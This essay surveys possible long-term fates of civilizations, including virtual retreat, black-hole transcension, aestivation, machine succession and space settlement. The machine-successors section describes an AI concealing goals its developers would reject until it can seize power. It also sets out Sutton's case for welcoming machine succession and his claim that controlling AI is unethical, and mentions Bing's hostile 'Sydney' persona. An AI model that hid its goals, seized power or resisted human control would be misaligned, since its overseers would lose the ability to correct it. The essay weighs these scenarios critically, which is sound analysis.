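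Miller doesn't expect the retreat to last, because some people would inherit a temperament that resisted it. Suppose 99 per cent of people give in, and each of their generations is only 0.6 times as large as the last. The other 1 per cent resist and grow by half each generation. The resisters would catch up after about five generations. But if more than a third of their children left for the virtual worlds, the resisters would shrink too, and the species could die out. On Miller's account, the retreat ends in either extinction or a return to ordinary life.

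Digital minds would not need to raise children, so they could avoid this kind of extinction and stay in their virtual worlds far longer. But some people might refuse to join them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought we had good reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experiences.

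If even a few people refuse for these reasons, the retreat is not universal. The thought experiment is less useful for predicting what most people would do. Nozick asks for one deliberate choice, but Miller's temptation consists of many small ones, and someone who would never climb into the tank might buy a slightly better headset every year. The tank is also solitary, whereas people in a shared virtual world could make real friends and prove real theorems, which would answer much of Nozick's objection. Children born there might never face the choice.

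A retreat into a virtual world is metastable at best, because even contented inhabitants would depend on physical machines that need power, repairs and protection from asteroids. An outside group that kept growing might also want the hardware for itself. The inhabitants could leave other machines to guard it, but their safety would then depend on those machines' competence and goals.

### Shrinking towards a black hole

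The futurist John Smart proposed a more extreme retreat in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He argues that intelligence becomes more capable by using space, time, energy and matter more densely and efficiently. If this trend continued to its physical limit, advanced civilizations would move into "inner space" and finally into conditions like those of a black hole.

Smart thinks this happens to every sufficiently advanced civilization, much as an embryo develops into an adult. Identical twins differ in many small details, but a few large features of their development are predictable. He suggests that black holes may be ideal places for computing, gathering energy and travelling forward in time. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so a civilization there could reach the distant future quickly by its own clocks. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he adds that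 civilizations in such places might be able to connect almost instantly and compare what each had learned.

Astronomers could test some of his hypothesis's predictions. The radio and television signals that leak from a young civilization should always cease as it matures. Older civilizations should be concentrated in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, so planets with signs of life should be rarer there than farther out. But neither result would be decisive, because a civilization might go quiet after switching to cables, and exploding stars might make the inner galaxy more dangerous for life.

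The comparison with an embryo is weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on many generations of their ancestors. Smart suggests that universes may reproduce through black holes, which could allow selection to act on them too, but nobody has observed a universe reproducing.

Density and efficiency can also conflict. A colder computer can do more with each unit of energy but needs a larger surface to radiate its heat away. In *Slysh haloes*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2026) calculates that a radiator at 12 kelvin (12 degrees above absolute zero) needs about 425 square metres per watt, nearly 400,000 times as much as one at room temperature. A civilization trying to save energy might therefore spread its computers over a huge area around its star instead of packing them together.

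Even a civilization attracted to black holes could stay outside them. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting on how to search for vast artificial minds that draw their power from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Such minds would still be in our universe, and astronomers might be able to detect them.

Under standard general relativity, nothing that enters a black hole can come back out, and anything that falls into a non-rotating one with a billion times the Sun's mass reaches the centre within about four hours. Unless that physics is wrong or incomplete, a civilization that went in would be destroyed, so its transcension would be a form of extinction. Transcension is an absorbing state separate from extinction only if minds can survive in such conditions and can never return.

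### Sleeping until the universe cools

Some animals aestivate, sleeping through a hot summer as others hibernate through winter. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that old civilizations are doing something similar. They would first spread through a large region to secure its resources, then wait until those resources can support more computation.

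The argument starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Some computation can avoid releasing this heat by never erasing anything, but every computer makes occasional errors, and correcting them requires erasure.

The radiation left over from the early universe fills space and is now at about 2.7 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. The radiation cools as space expands, but the accelerating expansion produces its own very weak radiation, which keeps the temperature from falling below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will reach this minimum in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits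 as it can today.

That figure is correct as a ratio of temperatures, but it is an upper limit. A working computer heats itself, so it can stay close to the minimum temperature only by running extremely slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider three ways a civilization might use all the ordinary matter in a supercluster, a large group of galaxies. The table adds the gain over computing at today's background temperature.

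| Way of computing | Working temperature (kelvin) | Running time (years) | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons might decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10³³ | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| Stop cooling where quantum errors take over | 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Run as close to the floor as possible | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first case, but its own formula gives about 10⁹⁰. The same fuel would allow about 10⁸⁵ erasures today, so waiting would be a mistake if the printed figure were right. In the third case, the civilization must pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic, but it requires matter to last for more than 10⁴⁴ years. They put the lifetime of protons at no less than 10³⁴ years, and nobody knows whether protons last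 long enough.

A 270-million-fold gain would still be enormous. Converting the Earth's entire mass into energy would then power as much computation as converting about 800 Suns would today. Minds that run as software could also pause during the wait and experience it as an instant.

But they would have to keep their resources safe. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain produces more computation on average only if the chance of losing everything is below about 1 in 20 billion per year. A civilization spread over many galaxies might achieve this, but an unforeseen enemy or a fault in its guardian machines could threaten all of those galaxies at once.

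Aestivation is temporary by design. The universe's temperature has a floor, so at some point a sleeping civilization would gain nothing by waiting longer. If the universe kept cooling for ever, waiting would always be better and the civilization would never wake. Once awake, it would use a finite store of energy, which would eventually run out.

### Whether waiting gains anything

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilization need not send its waste heat into the background radiation. The resource it uses up is *negentropy*, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder. It can use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

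Suppose a civilization has two equal blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the colder block. The process stops when both blocks reach 250 kelvin. If each block takes one joule to warm by one kelvin, the civilization can erase about 5 × 10²² bits before then. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so waiting for space to cool would not raise it. Today's universe is full of temperature differences like this, such as those between hot stars and cold planets.

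Waiting can help once the temperature difference between the two blocks is gone. They are still much warmer than space, and an engine could use that difference too. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, a civilization could erase about 2 × 10²⁵ more bits if it used this difference at once, with the background at 2.7 kelvin, but about 2 × 10²⁷ more if it waited until space was a hundred times colder.

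Bennett and colleagues reply that a civilization could build a large container and trap some of the background radiation inside to serve as another cold block. Because the civilization would keep both the radiation and the energy that went into it, it could reverse the process later and would not lose its reward for waiting. It could repeat this as long as it had matter for more containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to sleep until it has taken over all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it.

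This largely defeats aestivation as an explanation of the silence. It also gives civilizations another reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter would be useful for building containers. However, the reply relies on a simplified model in which the background can absorb unlimited heat, and Bennett and colleagues admit that a more realistic model might undermine both sides' conclusions.

Sandberg and colleagues mention sending waste heat into a giant black hole as another possible alternative to waiting. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. In principle, that would allow a gain of about 4 × 10¹⁶ today, far more than in the case they consider realistic.

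A civilization could also compute somewhat more efficiently around an ordinary star. Garrett points out that a computer at 10 kelvin can erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin, and that the outer parts of a planetary system are already that cold. He proposes searching there for the faint, cold glow of computers. Existing sky surveys should show a complete shell of them around a star as bright as the Sun, even thousands of light-years away, though astronomers might have mistaken it for a cloud of dust. Nobody has searched the surveys carefully enough to set firm limits on how common such shells are. Garrett accepts that civilizations short of building material might prefer small, hot computers near their star, because doubling the computing done by a complete shell takes sixteen times as much mass.

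### One group that keeps expanding

All three ideas face the *non-exclusivity* objection. An explanation of the silence has to cover every civilization, and every group within each one, because a single group that kept expanding could fill the galaxy. If there have been 500 civilizations and each had a 99 per cent chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them did so is less than 1 per cent. To raise that to 50 per cent, each civilization would need about a 99.86 per cent chance of turning inward. If each contained a hundred groups able to launch their own probes, every group would need about a 99.999 per cent chance.

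A civilization can turn inward and still explore outward. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That is roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilization absorbed in its own simulations could easily launch thousands of probes, and might want to as a precaution against disaster at home. Ivliev expects such expansion to be hard to see, so the lack of visible engineering doesn't prove that nobody is expanding.

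Smart answers that civilizations which resist transcension are rare "developmental failures", but rarity is not enough if one of them can spread across a galaxy. He also suggests that advanced civilizations might adopt an ethical ban on sending messages or probes, because these would make the recipients more alike. A ban would help only if the few who disagreed also obeyed it.

A universal retreat therefore needs a rule and someone to enforce it. Sandberg and colleagues accept this and assume that an aestivating civilization behaves as a singleton. It would leave machines running to stop its own members from starting early, keep out invaders and prevent younger species from launching self-replicating probes. These machines would have to follow their original orders for hundreds of billions of years, and the measures that protect a ruling institution's goals would be just as vulnerable to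 shared faults when used in the machines.

An active enforcer might also leave traces. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that something is preventing galaxies from losing matter. They say a civilization trying to save as much mass and energy as possible would probably steer galaxies apart before they collided, since collisions scatter material into space. Moving one large galaxy over a billion years would release as much power as 500 trillion Suns. We see no sign of this, so any dormant civilizations nearby must not be trying to save as much as possible.

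If we live in such a civilization's territory, its guards have allowed humanity to evolve and send its first craft out of the solar system. They would have to limit our technology, or bring us under their rules, before we could launch self-replicating probes.

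## Machine successors

A dormant civilization would leave machines in charge and expect to regain control when it woke. Other civilizations might permanently lose control to machines, which would then determine what happened next.

Suppose people slowly hand the running of the world to machines, have fewer children in each generation, and die out in comfort around the year 3000. The machines continue science, trade and building. Writers on the long-run future would describe this outcome quite differently from one another.

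This case falls between Bostrom's two kinds of extinction, transformation and dying out without a successor, because machines took over but nobody turned into one. Baum and colleagues would say that human civilization had continued after a technological transformation, because they count any civilization that traces back to today's population as human, even if it is led by machines that people engineered. They expect our biological descendants to become a different species eventually, so under a stricter definition human civilization would end even without machines. Kulveit and colleagues would call the same future an existential catastrophe if people had permanently lost the power to influence it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton regards succession by machines as the next stage in the development of the universe.

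Some of this disagreement is only about words. Baum and colleagues chose a broad definition to study the distant future without having to keep asking whether a civilization was still human. They don't claim that every such civilization would be good. The deeper disagreements are about whether the machines would be conscious, whether they would carry on anything people value, and whether people would have consented.

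### Descendants without genes

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like ageing parents, while the machines pursued their own goals. On this view, it matters little that the machines have no human genes, because they inherit human knowledge and culture.

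The historian of science Steven Dick applied a similar idea to aliens in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003). Culture changes much faster than biology, and Dick thought that any society able to improve its intelligence would do so. Most civilizations much older than ours would therefore be *postbiological*, meaning that machines had replaced the species that built them.

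The argument depends heavily on timing. Suppose every technological species builds its successors within a thousand years, and the machines then last a million years. Anyone who encountered one of these civilizations at a random time would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the original species in charge. But if half of all species never built successors and lasted as long as the machines, about half of the old civilizations would still be biological. Dick's conclusion therefore requires replacement to be common as well as hard to reverse, and we have no example of either.

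### The case for welcoming succession

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will go on to build minds more intelligent than ours; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

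Patel accepted all four steps, but they are less secure than Sutton suggests. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given those before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. A world authority could make the first step false and then prevent the third. The last step is doubtful too, since intelligence doesn't always bring power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans, so it could be true even if people stayed in charge in an altered form.

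In *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends greeting this change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that living things replicate without understanding themselves, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could improve minds in ways that reproduction can't. But Patel pointed out that today's developers don't fully understand the systems they train. Machines might therefore take over before anyone has the understanding that Sutton celebrates.

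Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole career. Sutton questioned whether any universal values exist to teach. He preferred the principle that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

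This principle is hard to combine with Sutton's prediction. Agreement counts as consent only if people could have refused. To refuse succession, humanity would have to stop every company and country from building successors, and Sutton's first premise is that no institution can act for humanity in this way. A person could still decline to use AI or to augment their own mind, but power would still pass to those who accepted. Succession could therefore happen against most people's wishes even if everyone who took part did so voluntarily.

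Sutton also objects on moral grounds to keeping machines under control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that some might be more like citizens than tools. The objection is much stronger if the machines can suffer or enjoy their lives.

### A civilization that nobody experiences

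One outcome that Bostrom classes as a "flawed realization" is a rich civilization of machines with no conscious experience. In 2014, he called such a society a "Disneyland with no children". It would be flourishing by most measures, but if experience is what makes a future worth having, nothing of value would remain after the last conscious creature died.

We could not tell from a machine civilization's achievements whether the machines were conscious. Bostrom notes that copied minds would transform the economy whether or not they had conscious experience, although whether they had it would matter a great deal in judging the result. Asking the machines might not help either, because a system that had learned from human writing could describe the taste of coffee convincingly even if it had never tasted anything.

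If people died out wrongly believing that their successors were conscious, nobody would be left to feel the loss. Delaying replacement for a thousand years to study the question would be a small sacrifice by comparison, since it would use up only about a millionth of the time the Earth should stay habitable. However, delay would be possible only if people could stop their competitors from going ahead.

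A civilization without conscious experience need not stay that way. Its machines might create conscious minds by accident, or because people had left instructions to do so. But competition would not restore consciousness unless conscious minds performed better, and a machine with other goals would have no reason to try to restore it.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Machines could take control suddenly. An AI system might have goals that its developers would reject, hide them until it was strong enough, and then seize power before people could respond. Several systems might also act together in this way. Either way, some AI would have to seek power and be able to defeat the people who resisted it.

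Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, *gradual disempowerment*, that requires no such plot. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit sums up the idea by saying that economies, states and culture serve people largely because they depend on them.

The economy is the simplest example. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of the United States economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most people have money because companies need their labour, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make the workers even easier to replace.

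Machines might not replace people completely at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams were more productive but their work reflected human values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people wanted while humans still appeared to be making them.

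Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, but this limit would not apply to one that machines could spread. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and later models were trained on their accounts, so other companies' systems could easily imitate it. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a pattern of behaviour can pass from one machine to another through human culture.

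States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes a tax on AI use, which governments would have to introduce before they lost their incentive to help people. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments share much of their oil wealth with citizens but give them little say in politics. The comparison therefore suggests that people who lost their economic importance might live comfortably but have little power.

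In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people might prosper while their share of income and influence shrinks. If people received all income at the start, and their total income then tripled while the economy grew 300-fold, their share would fall to 1 per cent. Human art might also flourish, as many Indigenous cultures in North America have done with modern technology, while having little influence on the wider society. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer meet their basic needs. Machines might, for example, outbid them for land and energy until food became unaffordable.

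Governments could tax the machines and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that trying to fix one system can put more strain on another in this way. A country that limited AI to protect its people might also fall behind less careful rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", because people would lose the usual means of correcting mistakes, such as strikes and revolts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose influence and that they never have a realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people could lose influence gradually, but their case that people could never regain it is weaker, because it depends on how capable and obedient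 the machines enforcing the new order would be.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) objects that people would still own the machines and land, and would receive the income from them even if nobody earned wages. If AI workers did receive 40 per cent of all income, a 50 per cent tax on their share would leave people with 80 per cent of the total. Wealth might become extremely concentrated, but some humans would still have a great deal of power.

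The response also gives reasons to doubt that presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control. There are few of them, so they could coordinate fairly easily, and if alignment had been solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Its guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

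Ownership could protect some people, which is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it might protect them less than the objection suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the advantages when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal authority without real control. The British government collects taxes in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend them.

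*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that the level of misalignment needed for gradual disempowerment might not last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people could use them to improve alignment further. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage this work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive between these extremes, where AI is somewhat unreliable but doesn't seek power.

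The response describes one way the problem could persist, in which people have time to act but gradually stop wanting to. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users, and people prefer systems that play down the long-term danger. They come to believe that machines deserve to pursue their own projects, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

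Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that would speed up disempowerment but neglect feedback that would slow it. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Skilled professionals who lost their jobs to AI might organize better, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over its use.

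Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and he calls this a "social singularity". People might then prevent disempowerment because it had been predicted.

Jedlička's examples make a smooth decline seem less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanization. He accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that people might lose control of AI permanently. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could withstand competition from the rest. The strongest reason for hope is that people have considerable power to resist as long as AI still depends on their labour, money and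 political support.

### Could people regain control?

Human control might return if the machines' civilization collapsed while people survived. But the survivors would inherit the remains of the old technology and face many of the same temptations to rebuild it. Suppose machine rule has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given thousand years, and that people then stay in charge for 200 years on average before machines take over again. Humans would be in control only about 0.2 per cent of the time. To keep control for longer, the survivors would need to learn from the first takeover and enforce a lasting ban on new machine successors.

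Machines, such as a benevolent AI, might also choose to return power. People could not compel them to do so, and any rebellion would face opponents able to copy their best minds and repair their losses quickly. Machine rule is therefore metastable while people survive, though it could be very hard to escape. If humanity died out, human control could return only if someone recreated people and gave them power. In practice, the loss of human control would probably be absorbing.

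The machines might unite under one authority, divide into rival powers, stop inventing or spread through space. They could also collapse, perhaps more completely than humans would, because computers eventually wear out and replacing them requires new chips, whereas a few thousand people can raise children without a factory. Stored copies of the machines' programs could not run until something rebuilt the hardware. Machine succession is therefore best understood as an absorbing set of possible civilizations that humans do not control. The machines might move among many of them.

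In *Post-postbiological Evolution?* (2018), Ćirković considered what could come next. His earlier paper *Permanence* (2005) explored the idea, from a novel by Karl Schroeder, that intelligence is an adaptation like any other and can disappear when it stops being useful, much as cave fish have lost their eyes. If simple self-copying machines could outcompete thoughtful ones, the successors might gradually lose their intelligence too, leaving something closer to an ecosystem than a civilization.

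## Expansion into space

A technologically mature civilization could send machines to other stars, use the matter there to build homes, computers and more machines, and send some of those machines further out. The settlers might be people, digital minds or machine successors. Once they had spread far enough, no asteroid or plague could reach them all, so expansion looks like a good way to survive. But a civilization that keeps growing also keeps changing, so expansion is an odd candidate for a final state.

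### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy still within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself out of the rock. The paper assumes that the replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it, because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a tree that produces more acorns.

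To power the launches, robots would dismantle Mercury and turn about half of it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. They could start with one square kilometre of solar panels. Every finished mirror would supply power for digging out the next, so even if each batch took five years to make and put into orbit, the planet would be gone after 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power, and that the launchers transfer half of that power to the probes.

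Nearly all of a probe's mass at launch is fuel for braking at its destination. The table gives three designs, with present-day distances.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking fuel | Mass at launch | Farthest distance (light-years) | Bright galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
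| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still short by astronomical standards. Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy. The chance of a safe crossing falls exponentially as the number of dangerous grains rises. If such grains were ten times as common, the farthest galaxies would need roughly 700 trillion probes each.

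The universe's accelerating expansion limits how far a civilization can spread, however good its engineering, because remote galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Even the fastest design could reach only about 2.4 per cent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe, and more become unreachable the longer a civilization waits.

### How growth could make survival permanent

Suppose that in each generation a colony either dies, with probability 0.2, or founds a second colony, with probability 0.8. Let q be the probability that the line descended from one colony eventually dies out. The line dies out if the first colony dies before founding another, or if it founds a second and both of their lines die out, so q = 0.2 + 0.8q². The solutions are 0.25 and 1, and the smaller is the correct one. The line therefore has a 75 per cent chance of never ending. For ten independent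 colonies, the chance that every line dies out is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Most of the risk of extinction comes at the start. The first generation accounts for 0.2 of the 0.25, and the fourth adds only about 0.004, because by then there are usually several colonies and all their lines would have to fail. The hazard rate falls so quickly that its total over all time is finite, and a civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if that total is finite. But if a colony's chance of doubling were 0.5 or less, every line would be certain to die out, however many colonies there were at the start.

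The number of colonies could not keep doubling for long, because they would run out of room. If a civilization fills a sphere whose edge moves outward at a steady speed, its volume grows by 1 per cent a year after 300 years and by 0.0003 per cent a year after a million. Survival does not depend on doubling, though. If neighbours resettle the sites of dead colonies, and colonies fail independently, even slow growth quickly lowers the chance that all of them will fail at once.

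### Disasters that colonies share

The estimate of one in a million holds only if the colonies fail independently. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance that all ten colonies shared a fatal software flaw, total failure would be about a thousand times as likely. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would be especially vulnerable, because billions of them would be copies of a few designs.

Ideas could also spread a disaster. A radio message travels faster than any ship, so instructions for a new weapon, or a faith that forbids having children, could reach thousands of settlements while they were still small. Thorstad doubts that the risk of catastrophe will ever fall sharply, and Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, points to settlement in reply. That reply works only if the settlements do not all have the same weaknesses.

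In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make humanity less safe. According to Crawford's summary in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney thinks colonies might compete for resources and go to war with one another or with Earth, and whoever learned to move asteroids could drop them on an enemy. Over time, settlers might evolve into beings that had little in common with humanity and might even exterminate it. Deudney also worries that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a dangerous AI, according to the EA Forum's *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*. He does support using space to monitor arms-control agreements and to protect Earth from asteroids.

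Drawing on Deudney's work, the philosopher Torres argued in Nautilus that colonizing the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that every second of delay is "immensely desirable". In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković replies that this picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously might delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

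A response to Deudney in The Space Review compares the threats to humanity with and without space settlements. It concludes that asteroids would make poor weapons, and that settlements would turn most near-term existential threats into catastrophes that some people would survive. Crawford, also replying to Deudney, argues that humanity already needs stronger common institutions to survive on Earth, and that a federation that handled only the problems its members could not solve alone might govern space too.

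Crawford's federation is plausible within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours. It is much less plausible between stars, where a court's ruling might arrive decades too late to prevent a war. Interstellar attackers would not need asteroids, because one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes, travelling at 80 per cent of light speed, carries the energy of about 215,000 megatons of TNT. A civilization able to launch 1.5 billion of these could aim some at inhabited planets. Deudney's argument is strongest for the early period, when there are only a few settlements and everyone knows where they are. Killing everyone would be much harder once people lived in thousands of systems, some of them secretly.

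Distance gives less protection against a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) discusses vacuum decay (the collapse of empty space into a different state) and other threats to whole galaxies, such as self-replicating machines. He worries that each new colony adds a place where someone might start such a disaster. If a billion colonies each had a one in a trillion chance per century of doing so, the combined risk would be about 0.1 per cent per century, and the disaster would probably happen within 100,000 years. Growth would then make extinction certain, rather than making survival permanent as it did in the branching example.

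One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that disasters on this scale are possible only if present physics is deeply wrong. If so, the risk does not simply add up from colony to colony. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that physics allows someone to trigger vacuum decay. A civilization with countless colonies would then have about a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself this way, which is a terrible risk but does not make doom probable. In the other 90 per cent of cases, no colony could ever trigger it.

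Another reader of the same essay pointed out that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some settlements beyond the reach of any single disaster. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support this. Their fastest probes could settle galaxies on opposite sides of us that are now nearly 27 billion light-years apart. Even light sent today could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light-years away, so a disaster that began on one side could never reach the other. But one that began near Earth could still overtake all the probes for at least the first two billion years.

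JordanStone thinks that before a civilization settles other stars, it may need a system of government that can prevent these disasters. If every colony in such a system runs the same guardian software, one flaw could disable all the guardians, but if each colony chooses its own, the least careful one may endanger the rest. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls colonization humanity's best chance of long-term survival but doubts that meaningful rules for it will be in place in time.

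### What a race would select for

If nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, it goes to whoever arrives first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who move from star to star under this rule. Consider two hypothetical groups whose ships take 20 years to cross ten light-years. One spends 20 years at each star building new ships, so it advances at a quarter of light speed on average. The other spends 30 years at each star because it also builds universities and gardens, so it advances at a fifth of light speed. After 10,000 years, the first group is 500 light-years ahead. The settlers who put speed first end up holding the frontier, whatever most settlers wanted at the beginning.

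Life at this frontier would be wasteful, because each settlement would turn everything it could into ships, and on average only one would survive to found another. Tough ships would therefore be extremely valuable. If an ordinary ship has a one in a trillion chance of surviving its journey, halving the risk per light-year raises that chance to one in a million, so a million tougher ships would found as many settlements, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

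Settlers who fell behind would tend to keep their ancestors' priorities and hurry after the front. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers would use up whatever supported rapid growth and ignore resources that yielded benefits slowly, such as most of a star's light. Such a civilization might cross a galaxy and leave most of it deserted.

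Hanson admits that slower settlers might follow and use what the first wave left. A second wave that, like the builders of gardens, moved at 80 per cent of the front's speed would at any time have reached about 51 per cent of the volume the front had reached. Selection for speed might therefore determine who lives at the edge but not who lives in most of the territory.

The race also depends on selection over many generations of hops. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would fly straight to their destinations, so two or three steps would be enough to reach nearly every star. With so few steps, they argue, settlers would have little opportunity to evolve towards wastefulness, and the founding civilization could keep its colonies' goals alike. According to *Space races*, they did not design this plan for maximum speed, so competition within a civilization might still favour other strategies.

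In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They might coordinate out of fear. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" everywhere just to stop dissidents from escaping and settling the universe first. That group might then control the whole reachable universe without wanting to use it.

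### Other civilizations in the way

The discussion so far has covered a universe with only one civilization. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if others are expanding too. The paper defines a civilization as "grabby" if it expands in every direction at a fixed speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and never dies unless another grabby civilization displaces it.

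Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humanity appeared so early. If advanced life requires n unlikely steps, such as the origin of complex cells, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe. This sets a deadline for a species like ours, which can arise only in a region they have not yet taken.

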